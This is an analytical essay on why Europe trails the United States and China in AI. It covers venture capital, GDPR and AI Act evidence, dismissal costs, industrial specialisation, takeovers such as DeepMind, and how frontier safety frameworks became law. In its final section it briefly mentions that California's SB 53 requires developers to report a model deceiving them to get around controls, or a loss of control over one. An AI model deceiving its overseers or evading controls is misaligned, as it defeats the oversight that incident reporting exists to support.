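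The European Parliament has been slower. Its legal affairs committee twice failed to find a majority for a draft, and employee rights appear to be the main dispute, according to Antena 3's *Planul perfect al Comisiei pentru start-upuri se destramă*. Trade unions fear that companies would use the new form to avoid national labour protections, while founders who campaigned for EU Inc complain that months of negotiation are emptying it of substance. Parliament has to settle its position before talks with the member states can begin. Governments would then have 21 months to put the law into effect, so no company is likely to use EU Inc before late 2028.

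The EU is also providing computing power directly. interface counts nineteen approved "AI factories", which give start-ups and researchers access to public AI computing, and five planned gigafactories, at a combined cost of more than €30 billion. Draghi suggested that public computing centres could give start-ups machine time in return for shares or royalties instead of payment, which would help companies that lack cash. Shared machines suit small companies better than a frontier developer, which needs a very large number of chips for its own experiments all year. Mistral, the European company with the most use for a gigafactory, would rather build its own capacity.

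## The view that regulation and employment law hold European firms back

Other critics blame European law. Some argue that digital rules, mainly the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the AI Act, deter investment in European technology companies. US Vice President JD Vance made this argument at an AI summit in early 2025, when he told the EU that it was "late to the race", according to The Regulatory Review's *Do Digital Regulations Hinder Innovation?*. Others argue that employment law makes it so expensive to dismiss staff that large European companies avoid projects that are likely to fail. The two arguments are independent. *Cost of Failure and Competitiveness in Disruptive Innovation* (Coatanlem and Coste, 2024) makes the dismissal argument but gives regulation little weight in fields such as semiconductors and cloud services.

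### Venture deals after GDPR

The GDPR, the EU's privacy law, limits how companies may collect and use personal data and allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide revenue. The EU passed it in April 2016 and began to enforce it on 25 May 2018. Compliance is a greater burden for a start-up than for Google, and in 2018 investors could not easily tell which products would comply, so they had some reason to put their money elsewhere.

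*The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) estimates the law's effect by comparing the change in European venture funding with the change in the United States over the same months, a method called difference-in-differences. Comparing Europe before and after the law would reveal little about the law's effect, because venture funding rises and falls for many reasons. Suppose that weekly deals fell from 100 to 90 in Europe while they rose from 100 to 105 in the United States. The method assumes that European deals would also have risen to 105 without the law, so it estimates the effect as a loss of 15 deals rather than 10. The estimate would be wrong if something else affected deals on only one side of the Atlantic at the same time.

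The data covered 21,726 deals between July 2017 and September 2018. Relative to the United States, the number of weekly deals in Europe fell by 17.6% and the average deal shrank by 39.6%. The effect was especially clear for companies less than three years old. But the data included only four months of enforcement, when uncertainty was probably highest.

In *Data Regulation and Technology Venture Investment*, Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021) extended the period to 2014–2019 and found 26.1% fewer monthly deals. The fall was similarly large when they compared Europe with a group of countries including Canada, Israel and Japan, so a boom limited to America is unlikely to explain the result. European and American trends had also looked similar before 2016. The fall was largest in the first six months, but part of it lasted into 2019.

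American investors pulled back the most. Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025) found in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* that the number of EU deals led by American investors fell by about 21%. The fall for EU investors was 13%, but that estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance. American investors also became more likely to join deals led by a European investor, which made up for some of the loss. Their caution matters more than a local fund's because Europe relies on them for much of its late-stage money.

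This is good evidence that the GDPR reduced investment in European start-ups. It is weaker evidence about AI, because the data end in 2019 and cover all kinds of technology companies. The effect is also small compared with the funding gap between Europe and the United States. A 17.6% fall in the number of deals and a 39.6% fall in their size together cut investment by about half. Even if that effect had been permanent and had applied in full to AI in 2025, the EU27 without the GDPR would have received about $32 billion in AI venture capital instead of $15.8 billion, while American firms received $194 billion.

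### Apps that disappeared and apps that never came

Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, looked at products instead of funding. They tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store quarterly from July 2016 to October 2019. About 100,000 apps normally left the store each quarter, but around 600,000 left in the quarter when GDPR enforcement began. Over the whole episode, about a third of the available apps disappeared, and the number of new apps per quarter fell by 47.2%.

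The apps that left had accounted for only about 3% of usage, so few people missed them. The drop in new apps is more worrying, because developers cannot tell in advance which apps will succeed. The number of new apps that went on to reach 100,000 installations fell by 40%, nearly as much as the total number of new apps. Using a model of demand, Janßen and colleagues estimate that in the long run consumers lose about a third of the benefit they get from apps. This estimate does not count the value of better privacy.

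Their study has no unaffected group for comparison, because the GDPR applies to any developer with users in the EU. In the year after enforcement began, 42.1% of EU developers' apps left the store, compared with 37.7% to 50% for developers in Israel, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and Taiwan. The case for blaming the law therefore rests on timing and on which apps left. Of the apps that asked for sensitive permissions, such as access to contacts, 29.7% left within a quarter, compared with 15.6% of the others. The number of new apps also fell in Apple's store, so a change in Google's own policies is not the cause. But that number had been falling since the middle of 2017. Janßen and colleagues think developers anticipated the law, though a crowded market would have produced some decline anyway.

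The law drove out Indian and Israeli apps about as often as German ones. A rule that binds everyone who sells in Europe, as this law and the AI Act both do, makes the European market less attractive, but it does not by itself put European sellers behind foreign ones. European start-ups can still suffer more because most of them sell at home first, and the venture studies suggest that they did suffer more.

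Meyers and de Streel (2026), in *Designing Innovation-Friendly Regulation*, cite a study by Knut Blind and colleagues in which the GDPR appears to have moved firms from radical innovation towards small improvements. They also note that the GDPR did not create the thriving privacy technology industry that European lawmakers had hoped for. In contrast, they cite the GSM standard for mobile phones, which the EU made compulsory and which helped Nokia and Ericsson become world leaders in the 1990s. They conclude that the effect of a rule depends on its design. The project's supporters included Amazon and Microsoft, but also several national regulators.

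### The AI Act

Researchers cannot simply repeat the GDPR studies for the AI Act. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024 (*Between Innovation and Oversight*, 2025). Its duties begin in stages, some of them still to come, and investors could have reacted to any of these steps, so there is no clear "before" and "after". American companies also cannot serve as a control group, because their AI funding rose enormously in these years for reasons unrelated to EU law, and a difference-in-differences estimate would count the whole resulting gap as an effect of the Act.

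The raw funding figures can be used to support either side. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026) reports that AI venture capital in the EU27 had not risen above its 2021 level by 2025. A critic could link this to the AI Act, which the Commission proposed in 2021, but that was also a record year for European technology funding of every kind. European funding for AI and computing start-ups then doubled in 2026, the first full year of the Act's duties for general-purpose models. Neither comparison shows that the Act affected funding.

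Opinion surveys do not settle the matter either. More than half of Europe's small and medium-sized firms name regulation and paperwork as their greatest challenge, according to a report by the employers' federation BusinessEurope that Jia and colleagues cite. Their answers do not show what they would have built under other rules.

The case against the AI Act therefore relies heavily on analogy with the GDPR, which fits some companies better than others. A ten-person firm that sells software for screening job applicants will have to document its data and manage risks before it can sell, and a larger rival can spread the cost of compliance over many more customers. For a frontier developer, compliance costs little compared with chips. If the Act holds back European AI, it probably mainly affects makers of specialised applications, where Europe is strongest.

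### The cost of closing a project

Dismissing staff is slow and expensive in much of Europe. A German company that makes people redundant has to compare employees by age, length of service, family obligations and disability, and start with those who have the weakest claim to stay, according to Works in Progress' *Why Europe doesn’t have a Tesla* (2026). Large redundancies also require talks with the works council, which employees elect. When Audi closed its Brussels factory after weak sales of an electric car, it agreed to pay €610 million in severance, or more than €200,000 per worker. The total was more than Audi lost by writing off the plant.

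Coatanlem and Coste argue that costs like these determine which projects are worth trying. They assume that closing a failed project costs four months of pay per worker in the United States and two years of pay in Europe. Pay is typically about 30% of a technology business's revenue, so closing costs 10% of annual revenue in the United States and 60% in Europe. They value a success at 100% of revenue in both places.

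If each company starts five projects and four fail, the American company gains 100 from the success and pays 4 × 10 = 40 for the failures, making a profit of 60. The European company gains the same 100 but pays 4 × 60 = 240, making a loss of 140. If the European company chooses safer projects and two out of three succeed, it gains 200, pays 60 and makes a profit of 140.

If a success is worth V and a failure costs C, a project breaks even when its chance of success is C / (V + C). With the same numbers, that is 10/110, or about 9%, in the United States and 60/160, or 37.5%, in Europe. Any project with a chance of success between those two figures is worth starting in the United States but not in Europe. Coste estimates, from experience and talks with executives, that about 80% of projects at large technology companies fail, so the typical project, with about a 20% chance of success, falls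 inside that range.

In *Cost of Failure, Disruptive Innovation and Targeted Flexicurity* (2025), Coatanlem and Coste replaced the assumed costs with estimates from about 250 redundancy plans. They divided the cost each listed company reported by the number of people dismissed, then by average pay. Infineon, a German chipmaker, reported €140 million for 500 redundancies, or €280,000 each, which is about 50 months of its average salary. The table gives their averages, their figures for research spending by technology and drug companies, the break-even rate calculated from the formula above, and Stanford HAI's count of notable models.

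| | Cost per dismissed worker, in months of pay | Break-even chance of success | Technology and drug research, share of GDP | Notable models, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | 2.5 | 6% | 1.8% | 0 |
| Denmark | 3.3 | 8% | 2.9% | 0 |
| United States | 7 | 15% | 1.6% | 50 |
| Sweden | 10 | 20% | 1.2% | 0 |
| Britain | 18 | 31% | 0.6% | 1 |
| Germany | 31 | 44% | 0.6% | 0 |
| France | 38 | 49% | 0.4% | 1 |
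| Italy | 52 | 57% | 0.1% | 0 |
| Spain | 63 | 61% | 0.1% | 0 |

Delay adds to the cost. German companies expected their redundancy plans to take 4.3 years on average, and only 11% expected to finish within a year. Microsoft announced 10,000 redundancies seven weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT and completed them by the end of March 2023, while it was investing $10 billion in OpenAI. Meta cut about 20,000 jobs in two rounds and moved money from its virtual-reality projects to AI. In 2024, SAP, Europe's software leader, was investing about $0.6 billion a year in AI, while Meta was spending $37 billion on computing infrastructure. Meta's revenue is several times SAP's, which explains only a small part of the difference.

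### How strong the evidence on dismissal is

The research figures in the table fall almost steadily as the cost of dismissal rises. Coatanlem and Coste acknowledge that this correlation does not establish a cause, and point to Denmark, where private research spending rose sharply after it reformed its labour market. A 2014 study they cite, by Griffith and Macartney, supports them in part. It found that multinational companies tend to place their radical research in countries with weak employment protection. This evidence is useful because the same company is choosing between countries, so differences between companies matter less. But the study also found that strong protection can increase the total number of patents, through small improvements to existing products.

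The cost estimates are rough. The American sample includes young software companies such as Dropbox, whose staff have not been there long, while much of the European sample consists of banks, telephone companies and old industrial groups. Older American companies paid more, 15 months at Verizon and 16 at Paramount, so part of the transatlantic gap comes from the companies' ages. The British average comes from 13 cases, all from 2020 or earlier, and the Danish average counts several companies that reported no cost as having paid nothing. Coatanlem and Coste admit that some figures are higher than anything they have seen in business. They would have expected 24 to 30 months in Italy, about half their estimate.

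The research figures have a different problem because they combine technology with drugs. Roche and Novartis account for much of the research attributed to Switzerland, including research they do abroad, and Denmark has Novo Nordisk. Low dismissal costs may have helped these companies, but they do not build language models. Denmark, Sweden and Switzerland had no notable models in 2025, while France, which has some of the highest dismissal costs, had one and is home to Mistral. The first three countries have only about 25 million people between them, so their lack of notable models does not disprove the argument. However, the best evidence for it comes from the drug industry rather than AI.

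A failed start-up also differs from a large company closing a department, because it goes bankrupt and its investors lose what they put in but do not pay the staff two years' wages. A venture investor made this point in a comment on Silicon Continent's *Failure Costs*, which supports the argument, and added that venture returns depend far more on a few big wins than on limiting losses.

Coatanlem and Coste argue that employment law lowers the price of start-ups, which often end up selling themselves to large companies, because a buyer who may later have to dismiss the staff will offer less. They calculate that this would reduce the returns of European venture funds by about four percentage points a year. Median returns between 1998 and 2022 were 9.4% in the United States and 4.4% in Europe, a gap of about five points. The similarity between the two figures gives only limited support to their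 argument, because a divided market or a shortage of late-stage money would also lower European returns.

The size of the possible payoff matters even more. Silicon Continent gives the example of a project that costs $15 million and has a one-in-five chance of paying $100 million. Closing it if it fails costs $1 million in California and $10 million in Germany. On average, the project gains $4.2 million in California and loses $3 million in Germany. But the break-even success rates are 16% and 23%, much closer than in Coatanlem and Coste's example, because the payoff is so much larger than the cost of closing. Investors have valued Mistral at roughly 20 times its expected revenue. With a payoff that large, the break-even rate would be about 5% with French dismissal costs and about 1% with American ones, before counting the money spent on the project itself. French employment law will hardly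 deter an investor who believes in such a payoff.

The argument therefore explains the behaviour of large established companies better than the shortage of frontier start-ups. It still bears on why Europe has no equivalent of Google or Alibaba, because SAP or Volkswagen might have tried to become one if they could have closed old departments as quickly as Meta did. Schoefer, in *Eurosclerosis at 40*, also suggests that rigid labour rules might contribute to Europe's weakness in technology, alongside problems with capital and the divided market.

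Reform would be politically difficult. Draghi's report accepts that restructuring costs put EU companies at a "huge disadvantage" in highly innovative sectors, but Silicon Continent notes that it says nothing more about them in over 300 pages. Coatanlem and Coste would loosen the rules only for high earners. Silicon Continent objects that workers would lose their protection once their pay crossed the threshold, which would discourage them from joining the most productive firms. Denmark lets employers dismiss workers almost at will and pays the unemployed up to 90% of their previous income for two years, at considerable public cost. Even with EU Inc, each national government would have to make most of these changes itself.

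### Bradford's reply

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, gives the fullest reply to the claim about digital rules. Bradford (2024), in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation*, accepts that the EU regulates technology more strictly and that the United States leads, but denies that regulation explains the American lead. Bradford blames four other things, including the shallow capital markets and divided single market that Draghi and Letta describe. The third is bankruptcy law, which in much of Europe is harder on founders who fail and so discourages people from starting companies or trying again. The fourth is migration policy, which has brought talented engineers and founders from around the world to the United States but not to Europe on the same scale.

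The timing supports Bradford. Amazon was founded in 1994, Google in 1998 and Facebook in 2004, and all three were already very large companies when the GDPR took effect in 2018. The gap existed before both the GDPR and the later AI Act, so neither can have caused it.

Critics of regulation can reply that the EU had privacy rules before the GDPR. The economists Avi Goldfarb and Catherine Tucker found that online advertising became less effective in Europe after an earlier privacy directive, and advertising paid for the growth of Google and Facebook. That directive dates from 2002, when Google and Amazon already existed, so it cannot explain why they started in America, but it could have made it harder for a European rival to catch up. The gap is old, but newer rules may still be widening it, as the venture studies suggest for 2018 and 2019.

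Bradford's own four causes need testing too. South Korea's five notable models are as hard to reconcile with Bradford's account as with Draghi's. Europe has about as many AI specialists as the United States, which is a problem for the migration argument. That argument may be right about founders, a much smaller group. Works in Progress quotes an estimate that 11% of American technology start-ups have a European co-founder.

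Bradford's point about bankruptcy is close to Coatanlem and Coste's argument, since both concern the consequences of failure, for founders in Bradford's case and for large employers in theirs. The economists Bartelsman, Gautier and De Wind, whom Silicon Continent quotes, treat firing and bankruptcy rules together as what determines how much a country benefits from risky technologies. Bradford's article is therefore much more a reply to Vance than to Coatanlem and Coste.

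### China and Britain

China also regulates AI. Since August 2023, national rules on generative AI offered to the public have required a security assessment and registration for services that could influence public opinion, and have banned content that the state considers subversive. These rules restrict model output more heavily than anything in the AI Act, yet Chinese organisations released 30 notable models in 2025. The comparison has limits, because the Chinese government also supports its AI companies generously and can relax rules that hinder them. But it shows that a country can check AI services before release and still have many strong developers.

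Britain is a better test, because it resembles its European neighbours in most other ways. It has no equivalent of the AI Act, and dismissing a worker there costs about half as much as in France. If regulation and employment law were the main reasons European firms lag, Britain should be well ahead of the EU. The comparison can't test the effect of the GDPR, because Britain was still bound by that law in 2018 and adopted similar rules. Jia and colleagues counted it among the affected countries for that reason.

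Britain had nearly as much AI venture capital in 2025 as the whole EU27. Silicon Continent notes that American venture funds in Europe concentrate on Britain and links this to the country's flexible employment law. But Coatanlem and Coste estimate that dismissing workers costs even less in Denmark and Sweden, where American funds have not concentrated. London's financial industry, the English language and DeepMind's presence are at least as likely to explain why the funds favor Britain.

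Britain and France have one model each. Britain spends 0.6% of GDP on technology and drug research, the same as Germany, although German companies pay much more to dismiss people. A supporter of the dismissal argument could fairly answer that Britain has gone only part of the way, since its figure of 18 months of pay is still more than twice the American one. But if the argument were right, Britain should still do somewhat better than Germany, and its research spending is no higher.

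The count of British models also leaves out DeepMind, which has been one of the world's leading AI laboratories for more than a decade. It has operated in London under British employment law and, for part of that time, EU privacy law. Those laws did not prevent frontier research in Britain, and they do not explain why an American company owns the laboratory.

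## The view that industrial specialisation and foreign takeovers explain the gap

Capital and law only partly explain why Europe has no company like Google or Alibaba that can fund AI from the profits of another business, or why DeepMind, Europe's most successful AI laboratory, belongs to an American company. Some economists attribute both to the industries Europe already had. Its big companies make cars, machines and medicines and spend their research money on them, so when a European start-up reaches the front of a new technology, the most likely buyer is foreign.

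### The middle technology trap

*EU Innovation Policy* (Fuest, Gros and colleagues, 2024), the source of the phrase "middle technology trap", compares research spending in the EU and the United States. Governments on both sides spend about 0.7% of GDP, but American companies spend 2.3% and EU companies 1.2%. American companies put about 85% of their research money into high-tech industries such as software, computer hardware, drugs and aerospace. EU companies put roughly half of theirs into mid-tech industries such as cars, chemicals and machinery, which apply new technology more than they create it.

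The table lists the three companies that spent the most on research in each place. The names for 2003 to 2022 come from Fuest and colleagues, and those for 2024 come from a chart in the German government's research report, the Bundesbericht Forschung und Innovation.

| | 2003 | 2012 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Ford, Pfizer, General Motors | Microsoft, Intel, Merck | Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft | Amazon, Alphabet, Meta |
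| EU | Mercedes-Benz, Siemens, Volkswagen | Volkswagen, Mercedes-Benz, Bosch | Volkswagen, Mercedes-Benz, Bosch | Volkswagen, Mercedes-Benz, BMW |

Amazon is missing from the 2022 ranking because its accounts do not separate research from infrastructure. *Europe's Middle-Technology Trap* (Dietrich, Dorn and colleagues, 2024), a shorter article by the same five economists and two others, estimated Amazon's research spending and ranked it first.

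Science|Business reported that only four EU companies were among the world's thirty largest research spenders in 2024, and all were German carmakers except Bosch, a German company that makes car parts. Volkswagen ranked eighth. In 2023 it had ranked fifth, spending €21.8 billion, according to the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (2024). Amazon's arrival in the ranking accounts for one of the three places Volkswagen lost. Including Switzerland and Britain adds drug companies such as Roche and Novartis, but no software company.

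Software's share of company research spending worldwide rose from 13% in 2015 to 25% in 2024. EU software companies' research spending fell 8.9% in 2024, partly because some of them dropped off the list of 2,000 large spenders that the figures cover. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Apple spent roughly €215 billion, about 15% of the list's €1,446 billion total. All the EU companies on the list together spent €233.8 billion, according to the European Commission's *2025 Industrial Research & Development Investment Scoreboard* (2025).

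Fuest and colleagues attribute the pattern to path dependence, meaning that past success in an industry makes further progress there easier than a move elsewhere. A carmaker already has engineers, suppliers and customers for its next car, but not for a search engine. European companies also had little financial reason to move into high tech. Over twenty years, average profit margins in the United States were about 7 percentage points higher in high-tech industries than in mid-tech ones, compared with only about 2 points higher in Europe. Leading software companies also tend to extend their lead, because a large market share pays for more research, which wins more customers.

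Herbertson, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Income, sovereignty, and cohesion*, argue that skills also help explain the gap. The know-how of a team that has already built a product is harder to recreate elsewhere than anything written in a patent. Students learn skills that nearby employers pay for, so Americans had more reason to specialise in software, and Europeans who did so had reason to move to America. Herbertson and colleagues also think most European cities are too small for companies to find rare specialists easily. According to interface, only a quarter of the EU's AI start-ups are in Paris, Berlin, Amsterdam, Munich and Stockholm combined, and the rest are spread across 95 other cities.

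### Whether specialisation is the cause

South Korea fits this view better than it fits explanations based on capital or law. Its largest companies make electronics, and Samsung ranks seventh in the world for research spending.

China is harder to explain this way. Fuest and colleagues found that its mix of company research in 2022 was closer to the EU's than to America's, yet China produced 30 notable models in 2025. They could reply that the mix was changing quickly, since Chinese companies' high-tech research had already caught up with Europe's by 2022. Huawei and Tencent now rank sixth and twentieth in the world. A country can evidently have a lot of mid-tech industry and still build AI if it also has a few large technology companies.

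The United States kept its carmakers too. General Motors and Ford still rank 24th and 29th among research spenders, so the software companies grew alongside them. Herbertson and colleagues suspect that Europe's old companies absorb capital and talent that new ones need. They may be right, but the American example suggests that Europe's problem is the lack of new companies rather than the research budgets of old ones. Fuest and colleagues note that Europe's most valuable listed companies mostly date back 50 or 100 years, or more. They did not have time to establish how far political lobbying by such companies, or too little radical research, is to blame.

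Fuest and colleagues' own figures show that specialisation explains less than it used to. They measured research spending as a share of sales and split the gap between the United States and the EU into two parts. One part exists because America has more high-tech companies, and the other because American companies spend more than European companies of the same type. The mix of industries accounted for more than 90% of the gap before 2013 but only 60% in 2022. According to Dietrich and colleagues, American high-tech companies raised their research spending from 8% to 13% of revenue over twenty years, while European ones stayed at around 9%. Europe's large car industry does not directly explain why its software and drug companies spend less than American ones.

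Path dependence also does not easily explain why Europe fell behind despite already being well established in one digital industry. Nokia and Ericsson were among its largest research spenders in 2003.

Some people see no problem in Europe's specialisation, since it may simply be doing what it does best and importing the rest. Dietrich and colleagues raise this objection themselves and answer that high-tech sales and profits have grown much faster than mid-tech ones for twenty years. Europe's position in cars is also less secure than America's in software. EU companies accounted for 45% of the world's car research in 2022, while American companies accounted for about 75% of software research. In 2024 EU car companies raised their research spending by 0.8%, Chinese ones by 11.9% and Japanese ones by 12.3%.

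### Cloud companies and electricity prices

The most direct link between Europe's industrial history and its lack of frontier developers is that it has no large cloud company. Amazon, Google and Microsoft built data centres for their own businesses and rented out capacity to others. When large AI models arrived, they already had machines, customers and profits. Microsoft also financed OpenAI, and Amazon and Google financed Anthropic, both of which lacked these things. The three companies hold more than two-thirds of the European cloud market, according to Herbertson and colleagues, so a European developer has to rent from its competitors' backers or, like Mistral, build its own data centres.

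In 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT, American software companies invested €104 billion in buildings and equipment, mostly computing power, while EU software companies invested €1 billion. Fuest and colleagues doubt that even generous government support could give European companies the computing power they need. They recommend spending more of the EU's research budget on risky early projects, as the American defence research agency DARPA does. That might help create a new industry in the long run, but it would not pay for data centres.

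Draghi's report found that EU companies also paid two to three times as much for electricity as American companies. This matters much more to a steelworks than to an AI developer. Mistral's 10-megawatt cluster would use 87.6 million kilowatt-hours in a year at full power. If electricity cost 10 cents more per kilowatt-hour than in the United States, the extra bill would be about €9 million, or 0.3% of what Mistral raised in September 2026. The owner of a one-gigawatt site would pay about €900 million more a year, enough to make them consider Texas, or Norway with its cheap hydropower. High prices therefore affect where companies put data centres more than who develops the models, since a developer can rent computing power in another country.

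### Four sales

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, when the London company was about three years old, reportedly for between $400 million and $500 million (*Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind*, 2014). Facebook had reportedly held talks with DeepMind the year before, so both companies known to have been interested were American. Many European companies could have afforded DeepMind, since even the higher price, €365 million at the time, was less than 2% of what Volkswagen spent on research in 2023. But a carmaker had no obvious use for a laboratory known for software that taught itself to play video games, while Google could apply the research across its business. In this way, specialisation leads to takeovers. Herbertson and colleagues call Europe an "incubator economy" because most potential buyers of its technology start-ups are American.

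The buyers of robot makers have been more varied. Teradyne, an American maker of test equipment, bought Universal Robots of Denmark in 2015 for $285 million, plus up to $65 million if the company met its targets. Midea of China made a bid for KUKA in 2016 that valued the German company at about €4.5 billion. Midea promised to keep KUKA's headquarters in Augsburg and to protect jobs until the end of 2023. Both companies still have their headquarters in the same places as before the sales.

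SoftBank of Japan agreed on 8 October 2025 to buy ABB's robotics division for $5.375 billion, according to SoftBank Group's *Acquisition of ABB Ltd's Robotics Business* (2025), but the sale is not complete. ABB had planned to list the division on the stock market as a separate company but chose to sell it instead. The price is about 2.3 times the division's 2024 revenue of $2.3 billion, whereas investors have valued Mistral at roughly 20 times its expected revenue. The difference shows that investors expect much less growth from robot arms than from AI models.

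The European Commission approved SoftBank's purchase of ABB's robotics business in March 2026 because the two companies' combined market position was too small to threaten competition, according to cash.ch's *ABB erhält von EU-Kommission grünes Licht für Verkauf von Roboter-Sparte*. RTTNews' *China Blocks SoftBank's Acquisition Of ABB Robotics Business* (2026) reports that ABB confirmed on 5 November that the Chinese office that reviews foreign investment for security risks had prohibited the purchase. *SoftBank Aktie* (2026), an article for German investors, describes the ban as covering only ABB's robot business in China. That business is still a large part of what SoftBank wanted, since China is the biggest market for industrial robots. ABB makes about 90% of the robots it sells there at a factory in Shanghai.

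At the start of December 2026, ABB and SoftBank were still working on the deal but had not announced a solution. SoftBank could buy ABB's robotics division without its Chinese business, the companies could find a new structure for the Chinese factory, or the sale could fail and ABB could return to its plan for a stock-market listing. China therefore had more influence than any European government over the sale of a European robot maker to a Japanese buyer.

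These sales matter for control, but they do little to explain the shortage of European humanoids, because all three companies mainly make robot arms. 1X, which moved to California without being sold, is a more relevant case for humanoids.

### What Google's purchase of DeepMind changed

A takeover can move the important decisions abroad even if the staff and the laboratory stay where they are. DeepMind's researchers stayed in London, but Google, as the owner, has the final say on DeepMind's budget, model releases and safety policy.

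The clearest early sign of this was the ethics board that DeepMind set up after the sale. The Guardian repeatedly asked DeepMind and Google who sat on it, what it discussed and whether it had met. The only on-the-record answer came in January 2016, when Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, told the newspaper, "It's an internal board, so confidential matters are discussed on that." The board may have done useful work, but outsiders could not tell whether it ever changed a decision. An independent British company could have been just as secretive, so the episode is better evidence of a lack of openness than of a change caused by the sale.

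The takeover also gave DeepMind influence within Google. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research team, and put Hassabis in charge of both. A London scientist now leads Google's AI research and has far more say over frontier AI than the head of any independent European company. He keeps that influence only as long as Google agrees, and the British government has no share in it.

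DeepMind would probably not have reached the frontier on its own. By the end of 2025 it probably had access to at least as much AI computing power as all of Europe hosted, and no independent European developer has had anything close to that. Its sale to an American company gave researchers in London the means to do the work, but it also let the buyer decide what happened to the results.

DeepMind's sale to Google can explain part of the gap in ownership but much less of the gap in capability. Google had 12 notable models in 2025. If all of them counted as European rather than American, Europe would have 14 and the United States 38, instead of 2 and 50. This is an upper limit on the sale's effect on the count, since much of Google's work takes place in California. Even then, Europe would have less than half as many as China.

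Governments now have more power to block foreign takeovers. Germany tightened its screening in 2017, the year after Midea's bid for KUKA, and since January 2022 Britain has been able to block the sale of an AI company on security grounds. But blocking a sale does not replace the money the buyer would have brought, and a start-up that expects a veto may move abroad before it becomes valuable.

### Applied and physical AI

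The optimistic version of the argument is that specialisation will help Europe as AI moves into factories, vehicles and machines. Europe has the industrial customers, the engineers who know what goes wrong on a production line, and the machines that generate data. China's veto of the ABB sale gives this some support. According to a *Financial Times* report cited in *SoftBank Aktie*, officials feared that data from working robots would leave the country and help train foreign AI models. Europe's factories produce the same kind of data.

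The best evidence on start-ups is interface's May 2026 study of 24,468 AI companies founded since 2012 in the EU, Britain, Switzerland and the United States. Of the five markets where EU start-ups are most active, the EU has more start-ups than the United States only in manufacturing and supply chain. That market ranks third for EU start-ups and eighth for American ones. The United States leads in general business software, healthcare, finance and research tools, with its largest lead in research tools, where it has 57% of the start-ups and the EU has 29%. In finance, the EU has 30% and Britain 19%, so Europe as a whole slightly outnumbers the United States, which has 47%.

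Germany is the only EU country that specialises strongly in any of the five, in its case manufacturing. In Munich, the share of AI start-ups in manufacturing is 57% above the EU average. But only 10% of German AI start-ups work on manufacturing, while 30% make general business software, where they face much stronger American competition. The data probably miss some American start-ups, so the EU's lead in manufacturing may be smaller than it looks. They also don't account for company size, so a hundred small suppliers of inspection software count for more than one dominant company.

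Experience in an industry also does not guarantee success with its software. Dietrich and colleagues acknowledge that German carmakers have built up large IT operations, which appear as car research in the research figures, but they add that the carmakers' IT problems keep making headlines.

A more serious objection is that European companies could lead in applications and still depend on foreign models. Franka's two-armed robot learned to fold clothes with a model from Google DeepMind, and the American export-control directive of June 2026 showed how quickly customers can lose access to a model. Open-weight models reduce this risk, because a company that has downloaded one can keep running it. Mistral makes open-weight models in Europe, but the best ones are Chinese, and their developers could stop releasing new versions.

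A European machine builder can decide what its robot may do, how fast it moves and when it must stop, but not what the developer of the underlying model tested for or which dangerous abilities the developer left in.

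## The view that the companies building AI write its safety norms

Whoever trains a model decides which dangerous abilities to test it for, usually before anyone outside the company has used it. On one widely held view, this lets developers write the safety norms for AI, so a continent with few developers has little say in them. Developers know their systems better than any regulator does, and nobody else can test a closed model without their permission. They also encounter new dangers first and have to respond long before a legislature can. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, argue that companies such as Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Baidu "set de facto standards" that other nations have to accept.

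A government can regulate what companies sell to its citizens, but it has much less control over how a foreign company makes a model. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, give the example of sexual images of children. Whether a model can produce them depends on the developer's choice of training data and safety training, but people can use the model to produce them wherever it is available. Schwab and colleagues count the EU among the "middle powers", which matter as markets or rule-makers but have no frontier developer of their own.

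### How a company policy became law

The frontier safety framework is the clearest case of a norm that began inside a company. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists nine versions of the policy so far in *Published company policies*. Other developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, then published frameworks with a similar design. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the frameworks cover testing and protections, such as better security against theft and safeguards on what users can do.

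Governments took up the idea at international summits. At Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, companies including Mistral agreed to let agencies from ten countries and the EU test their next models before and after release, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. In Seoul in May 2024, Britain and South Korea persuaded 16 companies to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The companies promised to publish safety frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not reduce its risks enough, the UK government announced. Nvidia, the American start-up Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI signed the commitments in February 2025, just before the Paris summit, MLex (2025) reported.

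The summits suggest that companies do not write the norms by themselves. Several developers had already written frameworks, but at Seoul two governments turned the idea into a promise by companies from six countries. The Frontier Model Forum has since worked on the details. It says frameworks are one of its four areas of work, alongside biology, cyberattacks and the security of the models, and that it began a series of technical reports on them in April 2025. That was almost a year after Seoul, so the forum was refining a norm that its members had started and governments had spread.

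California's SB 53 then made frameworks compulsory for large developers but left most of the content to them. The law does set some duties itself, including reporting any "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Such incidents include a loss of control over a model that kills or injures someone. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. New York's similar law allows 72 hours instead of 15 days.

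On incident reporting, the law went further than at least one leading company. OpenAI has no written requirement to notify any outside body of incidents, according to the survey answers in the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology. Anthropic, by contrast, has published a compliance document that follows the Californian and European reporting rules. California's rules still have gaps. According to a comparison with EU law cited by Schwab and colleagues, developers need not report near misses, and nobody has to add up related incidents that are each too small to report.

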